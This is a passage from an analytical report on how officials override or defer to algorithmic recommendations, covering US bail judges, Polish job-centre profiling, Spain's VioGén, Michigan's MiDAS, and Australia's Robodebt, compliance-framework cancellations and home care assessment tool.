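All of these judges often departed from the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. The override rates do rule out wholesale rubber-stamping. Judges who mainly wanted to avoid blame would also be unlikely to release more than half of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, although some of those releases depended on whether the person could pay bail.

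But this inference goes too far. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and just below that score have similar risks, so the recommendation itself appears to have changed the outcome of some cases. A judge who overrides one recommendation in five could also be approving the other four without reading the report. None of the bail studies isolates recommendations that were wrong for a reason the judge could have discovered.

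In the data from the mid-Atlantic city, too little reliance on the score was a more common problem than too much. Most judges' decisions fit the definition of algorithm aversion, though the data do not show that distrust was the motive. A judge may generally trust the score but wrongly believe that an out-of-state address makes a particular defendant an exception.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm make the city's bail decisions, at the existing release rates, would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. But it would also remove the judges who improve on the algorithm. The city could not easily let only those judges keep the power to override, because the estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The researchers suggest teaching judges which facts to ignore and giving them regular feedback on the defendants they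 released. Both ideas are sensible, but the study did not test either.

The wider evidence is thin. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One meta-analysis they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all the research is American, and most of the tools are simple points systems. Judges also have more independence than most officials, so a benefits officer with a supervisor and a target for closed files may find it much harder to disagree with recommendations 18% of the time.

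### Lawful aims that the score does not measure

The judges may not have been trying to minimise misconduct. A judge who releases a riskier defendant to keep him from losing his job has not necessarily made a mistake, even if the defendant later misses a hearing.

This reply is weak in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also tested several versions of it. Their study had counted a missed hearing as heavily as a violent offence, which could make judges who cared mostly about serious crime look careless. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were deliberately lenient towards certain people, such as the young, should have done well within each group of similar defendants, but at least 74% did worse than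 the algorithm in every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be trading accuracy for racial equality, since the more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2024 study by Rambachan that made more allowance for judges' aims. His method lets a judge attach any value to releasing defendants with particular recorded characteristics, and counts a mistake only when no such set of values could explain her choices. Even so, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges in his New York data made systematic errors of prediction. That figure is far below 90%, but it is a minimum, and it comes from a different city and a more lenient test. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved outcomes where they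 made these errors. Whether replacing all of their decisions improved outcomes depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

The reply is stronger in sentencing, where risk is only one of a judge's proper concerns. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' lenient departures from the risk tool were associated with the defendant's age, marital status and employment. Some of this leniency may be legitimate mercy. Departures were also associated with race, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences, and no lawful aim explains that difference. A researcher who judged departures only by later reoffending could not distinguish mercy from discrimination.

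Many welfare decisions resemble sentencing more than bail in this respect. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes homelessness services where official policy gives priority to the most vulnerable household, but agencies often judge caseworkers by whether families stay housed. A caseworker may override the policy to give a scarce apartment to a family that will benefit more from it. Unless she records that reason, her file will show only that she passed over a household in greater need.

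## Override records from public agencies

Case-handling software usually stores both the recommendation and the official's decision, so an agency can count overrides without running an experiment or tracking what later happened to the people affected. In counts from Polish job centres and the Spanish police, the override rate was about 5% or less. For the reasons given earlier, a rate that low does not by itself prove that the software is really making the decisions. Readers also need to know how much effort an override took and which changes officials could make that did not count as overrides.

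### Profiling in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". A counsellor interviewed each person and ticked answers on a screen. The software combined these with data already on file, gave each answer a score and proposed a profile. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III, about a third of the total, had almost no programmes open to them, and nobody could appeal against a profile.

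Counsellors could change the proposed profile before it took effect. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, ministry figures from 2015 show that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Other research puts the share below 4%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

These percentages are compatible. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If a counsellor profiled all of them once, an override rate of 0.58% would mean changing one or two profiles. About half of all counsellors could therefore have changed a profile at some point while accepting nearly everything the software proposed.

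*Poland*, an article by the German watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Excessive trust in the software is therefore a poor explanation for the low override rate, at least in those offices. But a counsellor who considers profiling useless may also see little point in correcting the result.

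Lack of time is a more likely cause. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate that this left counsellors 15 to 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the mental limits of individual officials and neglected such conditions. It identifies four groups of factors that shaped what Polish staff could do: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

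The Polish records cannot yield a detection rate because nobody can say how many of the proposed profiles were wrong. The ministry adjusted the scoring on pilot data so that about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others, rather than estimating people's chances of finding work. In 2015 it changed these targets to 70% and 15%. The law required help "appropriate" to a person's needs, but there is no agreed answer to what is appropriate, as with undue hardship in Brandt's case.

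### Unequal effort

Polish counsellors had to type a justification only when they disagreed with the software, and the ministry could inspect what they wrote. The screen also displayed a highlighted warning that the system registered every change of profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska regard the justification as one reason why counsellors made so few changes. If it took two minutes to write, it would have lengthened the average interview by almost 40%.

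The record also made it easier to blame counsellors for changing a profile than for approving one carelessly. A change was recorded with a name and a reason that an inspector could question, but the record didn't show whether an approval had been careful. Because counsellors also faced extra blame for a failed override, as described earlier, one with a mild doubt about a profile had good reason to keep it to herself.

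Caseworkers who use Avola, the Dutch tool for assessing welfare claims, may face a similar imbalance. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* reports that a legal adviser from a civil-society organisation suggested caseworkers might be under time pressure not to disagree with Avola. The adviser also said they have to justify disagreements in a report that quality assurance staff check. This is an outsider's account, so it is weak evidence of the city's procedure. If it is accurate, colleagues are likely to question a caseworker who wrongly rejects a correct recommendation but not one who approves a wrong recommendation.

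Under such a procedure, an agency can easily come to believe that its software hardly ever fails, because the approved errors never reach the people who check quality. That belief may rest on little evidence. The city's human rights assessment of Avola described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", but also noted that error metrics were not tracked. Complaints could reveal some of these errors, but the researchers suspect that the city may handle complaints one at a time without looking for patterns.

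There are good reasons to make officials explain an override. The Polish government introduced profiling partly because counsellors had been distributing help arbitrarily and favouring the people who were easiest to place. Under its handbook, counsellors could still change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and her answers. A ground this vague could hide a good deal of prejudice, and having to write it down might make a counsellor reconsider. This supports requiring reasons, but not requiring them only when the official disagrees with the profile.

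Paperwork is unlikely to explain all of the Polish override rate. The Allegheny hotline workers often overrode mistaken flags even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but a supervisor may be easier to persuade than a distant ministry. To measure the effect of requiring a justification, the Polish ministry could have dropped the requirement in some randomly chosen job centres and compared the rates. It would also have needed to check whether the extra changes were right, since the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that making corrections easier leads to more bad corrections as well as more good ones.

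### Changes that nobody counts

Polish counsellors could also influence the profile without overriding it, because they chose which boxes to tick and the unemployed person could not see the screen. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was personal hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the score.

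Other answers came with conditions that the form could not record. Someone might be willing to commute for three hours a day, but only for a good wage, and the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as willingness. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they already knew the answer. They did not have to justify any of these choices. If the counsellor got the profile she wanted, she approved it, and the ministry counted her in its statistics as agreeing with the software.

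*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, summarises research on how clerks used the tool. It was published by HIIG, a German institute for internet research. Many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Others used it as part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. An override rate of 0.58% therefore understates how much clerks influenced the results, although nobody has measured by how much.

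These hidden changes could help or harm the client. A counsellor who adjusted a profile to suit the client might give them access to a training course. But a counsellor who steered a homeless man into profile III cut him off from most support, and he could not correct the answers or appeal. By making it laborious to disagree openly, the ministry may have encouraged counsellors to use their discretion where nobody could review it.

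### The Spanish police and VioGén

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer answers questions about the assault, the man and the woman's circumstances, and a formula converts the answers into a risk level. The police must provide the protection measures set for each level. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) reports more than 7.1 million assessments since July 2007 and introduces a new version, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025. The system was still in use in May 2026, with four risk levels from low to extreme, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026).

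*Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an audit by Eticas, a foundation that examines the social effects of algorithms, states that the automatic risk level remains unchanged in 95% of cases. Its English summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes that the decision is "being left to an algorithm". The 95% figure comes from a study that Zurita Bayona published in 2014. The ministry issued new instructions on the assessment in 2016, 2019 and 2025, so the figure describes a much earlier version of the system and does not show what officers do now.

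AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that officers can increase the score if they see a higher risk. Allowing them only to raise it is a sensible precaution, because it prevents an officer who doesn't take a woman's account seriously from reducing her protection. But it also makes the 95% of scores left unchanged harder to interpret, because they would include cases in which the officer thought the level too high but couldn't lower it, and cases already at the top of the scale.

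The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. After an officer worked through 35 yes-or-no questions, the VioGén software rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating instead of overriding it, and her husband later killed her. No one could tell from the database entry alone whether the officer deferred to the software or weighed the beatings and still judged the risk to be low.

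The table compares the Polish and Spanish counts with the American bail decisions described earlier.

| Decision | Date of figures | Overridden | Direction | What an override takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of an unemployed person, Poland | 2015 | 0.58% | Towards more or less help | A typed justification that the ministry can inspect |
| Risk level of an abused woman, Spain | 2014 | About 5% | Towards more protection | The officer raises the score by hand |
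| Release before trial, mid-Atlantic US city | 2016–2020 | 18% | 12% of release and 54% of detention recommendations | The judge announces a different decision |

The judges had facts that the algorithm had not used, whereas the Polish counsellors had only a few minutes and a form, and exerted much of their influence before the software produced a result they could override. The override records therefore don't rank the groups by how independently they think.

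Outsiders have struggled to get better figures for VioGén. The Eticas foundation found that most studies of the system came from researchers who had helped to develop it. It had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit several times since 2018. When nothing came of this, it reverse-engineered the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports women who have survived abuse. Catalonia has been more open about RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend or behave dangerously in other ways. The Catalan authorities commissioned an audit themselves, which appeared in early 2024 (Martínez Garay, 2025, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*).

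The Spanish ministry could probably calculate a current override rate from its own database. If officers had changed 5% of all assessments up to January 2025, there would be about 356,000 overrides. Researchers could use these to see which kinds of cases officers consider underrated, and whether the women in those cases were attacked more often than others with the same automatic score. They would need to account for the extra protection that comes with a higher risk level, since it may prevent attacks that would have shown the officer was right.

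### Reading a count for patterns

Override records become more informative when an agency breaks them down, most simply by the direction of the override. For every 100 defendants, the bail judges detained about ten whom the algorithm would have released and released about eight whom it would have detained. Overall, they were no more lenient than the algorithm, even though they rejected a far larger share of the recommendations to detain than of those to release. The shares differed so much because recommendations to release were much more common.

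Changes in the override rate over time can also be informative, especially when the software changes and the people it assesses do not. The Polish ministry expected its new targets to reclassify more than a tenth of the unemployed. Counsellors who compared each profile with the person in front of them should have noticed some of these changes, and their override rate might well have shifted. An unchanged rate would have suggested that many counsellors were not looking closely, though many of the people affected may have been borderline cases for whom either profile seemed acceptable.

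Comparisons between offices can point to pressures that are not visible in a national average. If two job centres serve similar people and one overrides ten times as often, the staff, the managers or the caseload probably explain the difference. But such comparisons are unreliable when override rates are very low. At 0.58%, an office that profiles 1,000 people should make about six changes, and chance alone could easily produce anything from two to 11. A league table based on these rates would mostly reflect chance.

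An agency learns little about approvals from its override records, even if it sorts the overrides into detailed categories. An override log for the recorded meetings in Douglas County would have contained only the final decisions. Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts, so they could tell whether workers had discussed a score before going along with it.

### When the recommendation is a text

Language models make overrides harder to define. An agency can use a language model to summarise an asylum interview or draft a ruling on an unemployment appeal, and the official then edits the text instead of accepting or rejecting a score. The text is still a recommendation, since it proposes a decision or a version of the facts on which a decision will be based, but the agency no longer has an obvious action to count as an override.

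A useful override record would have to separate changes to the outcome and the facts from changes to the wording. Suppose Hanna Brandt's officer receives a drafted letter stating that Brandt earned 2,400 euros in March and must repay her housing allowance. The officer softens the tone, corrects the address and rewrites half the sentences, but leaves the demand for repayment in place. Measured by the number of words changed, this is a large departure from the draft, though Brandt must still repay. Another officer reverses the decision by changing only "must repay" to "need not repay", which the same measure would count as a minor edit.

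Even that record would not show what the draft left out. If a summary of Brandt's file lists two wage payments in March but not that one of them was early, it contains no false statement for the officer to correct. She would have to open the payslips to find the missing detail, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Accepting the summary would be an omission error in Skitka's terms, but the log would show it as a text that needed no editing.

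Drafts also make rejecting a ruling more work than accepting it, even where no rule requires officials to justify an override. An official can accept a finished ruling by signing it, but to reject it she may have to write a new one, with its own account of the evidence and the law, while other cases wait. She may therefore correct details in a ruling whose conclusion she doubts, because editing it is much quicker than writing a new one.

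In the Polish case, the justification at least had to come from the counsellor. When software drafts a ruling, it also drafts the reasons, which may be fluent and specific to the case whether or not the official has read the file. A full page of reasons under every approval therefore does not show the agency what the official considered before signing.

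## Official inquiries into automated benefit and care decisions

Ombudsmen, royal commissions and parliamentary committees can obtain internal emails and legal advice that researchers rarely see. Their inquiries usually begin after an agency has harmed people. In Michigan, staff took part in thousands of fraud findings that turned out to be false. In Australia's unemployment system, Parliament gave officials discretion, but the agencies never built a step where they could use it. In Australian home care, the government deliberately removed the power to override automated decisions.

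### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared the earnings claimants declared with the wages employers reported. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), at a stage when it had to accept the plaintiffs' account as true. When the figures differed, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, it recorded fraud. The state could then reclaim the benefits, add a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

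Some false accusations arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the software could spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned 6,000 dollars in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have hidden about 460 dollars a week. Hanna Brandt's agency made the opposite mistake when it counted two months' wages in one. Checking the payslips would have settled either case.

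The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, and published the results in 2017.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Another figure in circulation, 93%, comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 findings that the software had made alone.

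The difference between 85% and 44% may reflect either the work of the staff or the cases they received. Suppose they received the same mix of cases that the software decided alone, so that of every 100 accusations, 85 were false and 15 true. To bring the share of false findings down to 44%, they would have had to clear 73 of the 85 innocent people and none of the 15 guilty ones, leaving 12 false findings among 27. That detection rate, 86%, would be better than almost any in the experiments described earlier. But if staff received cases with stronger evidence, of which only 44% were false, they could have approved every accusation and produced the same figure. Distinguishing these possibilities would require knowing how many accusations staff dropped, but the review covered only those that ended in a finding of fraud.

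Even on the favourable assumption, staff took part in about 9,900 false findings. The review's category covered any degree of staff involvement, so staff may have fully investigated some of these cases and only glanced at a screen in others. The figures also do not show why the mistakes happened. Staff may have trusted the software too much, or they may have had only a wage discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire as evidence.

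Neither of those can establish fraud, which requires intent. If a person misreports earnings because the form is confusing, the agency can reclaim an overpayment but should not add a fraud penalty. Staff had to hear the claimant's explanation to judge intent, but they often did not get one because the procedure treated silence as guilt.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with income averaging. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' annual tax records with the income they had declared each fortnight. It often spread the annual figure evenly over the year and demanded repayment of the difference, which was unlawful. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did". Its report led the government to start work on a general law on automated decisions. Both later Australian inquiries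 refer to it.

### Cancelled payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework is the set of rules and software that Australia has used since 2018 to penalise job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Private employment service providers set most of the tasks. A job seeker who fails one without a valid reason may receive a demerit, and enough demerits put them in the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After a third, the payment is cancelled, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The payment is below the poverty line, so someone who goes four weeks without it may lose their home.

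The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the final step worked. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, investigated whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If the official found none, they recorded the failure on the computer, and the software immediately cancelled the payment. This design was defensible at first, because the law said that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty when there was no reasonable excuse, which left nothing else to decide.

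In April 2022 Parliament changed the law so that an official who found no reasonable excuse for a person's failure "may", rather than "must", cancel the payment. The official now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. The explanatory papers gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The software did not change. It still cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded that there was no excuse, and officials did not consider whether cancellation was the right response.

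| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The law gives officials discretion over cancellation, and the software stays the same |
| 4 July 2024 | The head of the employment department pauses cancellations under the amended section |
| 24 September 2024 | The department pauses cancellations under a related section |
| 4 December 2024 | The head of the department formally tells the Ombudsman about the problem |
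| August 2025 | The Ombudsman finds the cancellations contrary to law |
| December 2025 | The Ombudsman finds the department's approach to compensation unfair |

The department had drafted the amendment itself, yet failed to apply it. In February 2025 it explained that the change was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so nobody had planned to alter anything. The policy team told the Ombudsman it had thought the legal team understood how the automated process worked. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error. Officials probably followed the established procedure correctly, so a check against that procedure would have found nothing wrong. Only someone who compared the procedure with the amended statute would have noticed the missing step.

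The same 2022 law required the head of the department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias in digital employment services. The department drafted the framework but postponed it after the Robodebt commission reported, so that it would fit a wider government policy on automated decisions. More than three years after Parliament required the framework, the department still had not issued it. The Ombudsman accepted the wish for consistency but pointed out that the department could have issued the rules and revised them later. It is hard to know whether the rules would have exposed the missing step, because general principles do not specify which screen a programmer needs to change.

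Automation bias cannot explain these cancellations, because the software made no recommendation about discretion for officials to defer to and gave them no way to exercise it. An official who wanted to spare someone a cancellation could perhaps have interpreted "reasonable excuse" loosely, though the Ombudsman gives no evidence that anyone did. Polish counsellors did something similar when they chose their answers to get the profile they wanted.

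An auditor who asked only whether a person had taken part in each cancellation could have missed the problem, because an official had investigated the excuse. A record of human involvement is useful only if it shows which question the person decided. Australian social security law also treats a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision of the head of the department. This makes the head formally responsible for the decision, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has considered the case.

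### How many people lost payments

The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 decisions between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, so some people lost their payment more than once.

Another 45 people received automated cancellations after the July pause, under a different section of the law. The department did not pause cancellations under that section until September. Adding these people brings the total to 1,009, provided nobody belongs to both groups. This is a reasonable count of the people the agencies have acknowledged, but it combines cancellations made under two legal powers.

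The figure of 9,642 is almost certainly a copying error. The Ombudsman's first report gives the number as 964 followed by a superscript footnote number 2, and the two run together when someone copies the text. The headline of IDM's trade press article, *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, may rest on the same error.

There may have been many more unlawful cancellations. The second report mentions concerns about cancellations under the section that covered the 45, and cites a September 2025 article in The Guardian with a headline figure of more than 300,000 people. The Ombudsman did not investigate those decisions. The 964 are therefore only the people affected by one error in one section, and may not include everyone the system treated unlawfully.

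First Nations people made up 46% of the 964, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service over roughly the same period. The department's records also showed that 24% of those affected had at least one recognised vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. The disparity could have arisen before the missing step, when providers set tasks and gave out demerits. But an official with discretion might well have found cancellation inappropriate for these people.

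By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 people and paid 604 of them a total of 872,963.80 Australian dollars, an average of about 1,445 dollars each. The Ombudsman criticised it for making people find old information to support further claims when the agency had made the error. Nobody can say how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances, because officials would have had to make those judgements at the time.

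The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) reports that both agencies accepted the first report's seven recommendations. The recommendations include keeping cancellations paused until the process complies with the law and providing annual training in how to exercise discretion.

A new screen with a box for discretion would not be enough, because officials also need to know the person's circumstances. The second report found that providers gave Services Australia too little information about job seekers for it to investigate their failures properly. If a provider never passes on that a person was sleeping in a car that week, for example, an official may conscientiously consider whether cancellation is appropriate and still cancel the payment. The report also found that officials overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions,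 so human review did have some effect elsewhere in the same system.

In June 2025, an outside review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the software had become increasingly unstable. Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. An official who uses her new discretion carefully may still be considering a failure that the system recorded wrongly.

### The removal of the override in home care

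The employment department overlooked a discretion that Parliament had created, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing knew that its Integrated Assessment Tool for home care would prevent assessors from changing the level of support. The papers it released include an email with the subject "Dot points on override", sent on 14 October 2025, about two weeks before the change took effect.

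Funding for home care is limited, and the department argues that a standard method allocates it consistently and fairly among applicants. This is a serious argument, because assessors with full discretion could give two people with the same needs different levels of support, and families who know how to argue would probably do better than those who don't. Increasing one client's support could also leave less money for others, who would never learn why they had to wait longer.

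But a consistent tool can still be wrong, for example by underestimating the needs of everyone with a particular illness. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) makes this accusation about motor neurone disease, in which people can quickly lose the use of their muscles. A fixed calculation also doesn't guarantee that similar people receive similar support, because assessors still choose the answers that go into it. Two assessors may disagree about whether a man who can dress himself on a good day counts as able to dress. To support its claim of consistency, the department would need to show that different assessors who visit the same client usually arrive at the same level.

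Assessors and their supporters object mainly that the system wastes professional judgement. The Medical Republic reported that Senator David Pocock asked at a hearing what the point of the assessors was if they could not override the algorithm and it did not use their written observations. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. HelloCare (2026), a news site for the sector, reported that assessors had been told they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results.

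Critics also doubt the calculation. An article in Aged Care Insite points out that the tool combines 11 validated tests, each with its own error rate, and argues that these errors compound. They might, but errors in separate tests can also partly cancel out when a formula adds up the scores. The article's stronger objection is that no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict the services people need. Without such studies, neither the department nor its critics can say how accurate the tool is.

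Politicians have called the algorithm untested, while the department cites its 2023 trial, described earlier, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. EconoTimes reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had therefore tested much of the questionnaire, but not the final system under the current rules.

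### What happened when people asked for a review

Department officials told a Senate hearing that they had received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions in its first five months (about 198 a month), compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 (about 14 a month). The figures appear in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a web page by David Batt, an opposition member of parliament. The increase is strong evidence of dissatisfaction but weaker evidence of error, because the reform also changed the levels of support and attracted much publicity. If assessments continued at the pace of 2024–25, only about 1% led to a request.

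Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people, lists the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. This cannot be the error rate for all assessments, since people ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong. It may also miss errors among the withdrawn requests, for example if frail applicants gave up. The 102 people without legal standing may have included relatives who applied on someone's behalf without the right authority, and the decisions they objected to might also have been wrong.

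If the rules bound reviewers to the algorithm's result, as they bind assessors, reviewers could correct a wrong answer on the form but could not change a level that followed from correct answers. The 132 changes would then mainly be corrections of assessors' data-entry mistakes, and anyone whose form was accurate but whose level was too low would have been among the 92. The published totals do not distinguish these cases. The department could make the totals much more useful by recording why each decision changed.

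### Attempts to restore the override

Pressure on the government grew through 2026. In February the independent member of parliament Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The comparison with Robodebt is apt in that both systems removed a human check. But Robodebt had no legal basis, whereas the law authorises the home care algorithm and bars assessors from replacing its result. A court could declare Robodebt's debts unlawful, but restoring the assessors' judgement would require new rules or a new law.

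In April the Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted at the time that the Ombudsman was not directly investigating the algorithm. The health minister announced a separate three-month review in June, but Egan's *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (2026) reported that it would not consider human oversight. The review could therefore improve the tool's scoring without addressing what an assessor should do when the score is still wrong.

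On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* explains that the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. It also reports that the industry body Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* states that the government is blocking the bill in the House of Representatives. This is a weak source, but the bill had evidently not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace the system's decisions.

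Like the Spanish police under VioGén, assessors would be able to raise the level set by the tool but not lower it. This protects clients from an assessor who wants to cut their support, but it also means that every override would cost money, while clients whom the tool had placed too high would keep their level. If the budget stayed fixed, the extra support would most likely mean longer waits for others. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that in October 2025, before the change, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

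The Ombudsman published the results of the investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes reported that the Ombudsman found the department's administration of the system unreasonable and said that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt commission. One called for plain explanations of automated decisions, a way to have them reviewed, and public access to the rules behind them. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

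The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result. The audit office describes the algorithm as rules-based, so the same answers should always lead to the same level, and experts should be able to reproduce a result if the published information is complete.

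The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates, the officials who formally make the decision, replace a result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The Senate's bill gives this power to assessors instead. A delegate may have only the assessor's notes, whereas the assessor has usually observed the client in person. But a delegate who handles many files can compare clients and may be better able to keep decisions consistent. "Best interests" is also a loose test when money is short, because nearly everyone would benefit from a higher level of support. Delegates would need guidance on how far a result must be from a client's needs before they replace it.

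The department did not commit to such a law and instead referred to its escalation process for complex cases, which is narrower. The government still plans to open the review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

A route for exceptional circumstances could help someone with a rare illness that the questionnaire handles badly. It is less likely to help a client whose level is one step too low for an ordinary reason, such as a daughter who has stopped visiting. Its usefulness also depends heavily on how much work an application takes. An assessor who must show that a case is exceptional would have even more reason than the Polish counsellors to leave a doubtful result unchanged.

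In November 2026 a Senate committee added its support for a broader power. It recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, and that there be a review of what older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The committee had been examining the whole home support programme since November 2025. Its terms of reference, set out in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*, cover prices, fees and the effects on hospitals and residential care, but do not mention the algorithm.

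In its interim report, the committee blames faulty scoring for severe delays and for pushing people into hospitals or residential care too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Too little help at home could plausibly lead to early admission. But delays also come from a shortage of assessors or funding, and separating these causes would require comparing similar people who received different levels of support. Yesil Science also warns, fairly, that letting clinicians override the software does not correct its flaws.

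### Failures without a rate

Inquiries are a poor guide to how often the human steps in automated decisions fail, because they follow scandals. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal led to a parliamentary inquiry, but an office where officials correct the software's mistakes is unlikely to face one. Harmful overrides are also easy to miss. If assessors had kept their power and some had used it to favour persuasive families, the clients who lost out would probably not have known they had grounds to complain.

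The Ombudsman investigated whether the agencies had acted lawfully and reasonably, which does not always require knowing how accurate a system is. The cancellations of unemployment payments were unlawful even if an official would have cancelled every one of them. Leaving a clinically inappropriate result in place may be unreasonable however rare such results are. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the home care algorithm's clinical results were correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. The finding therefore cannot show that an override would make decisions more accurate overall. That depends on the share of wrong results and how well assessors can identify them, and nobody has measured either.

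The Michigan agency could report error rates because it reviewed its past decisions, but it reviewed only findings of fraud, and only after the harm was done. The Australian government could do better in the independent review due in 2027. Reviewers could draw a random sample of several hundred completed assessments and send two experienced assessors to see each client, without telling them what level the algorithm had set. If both assessors independently chose the same higher level, the tool's result would probably be too low. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the tool, the department's argument for a standard method would look much stronger.

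## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

Several data protection laws restrict decisions that a machine makes without human involvement. If any involvement were enough to escape the restriction, an agency could keep its software unchanged and add an official to approve the results. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide when an official's involvement counts as meaningful.

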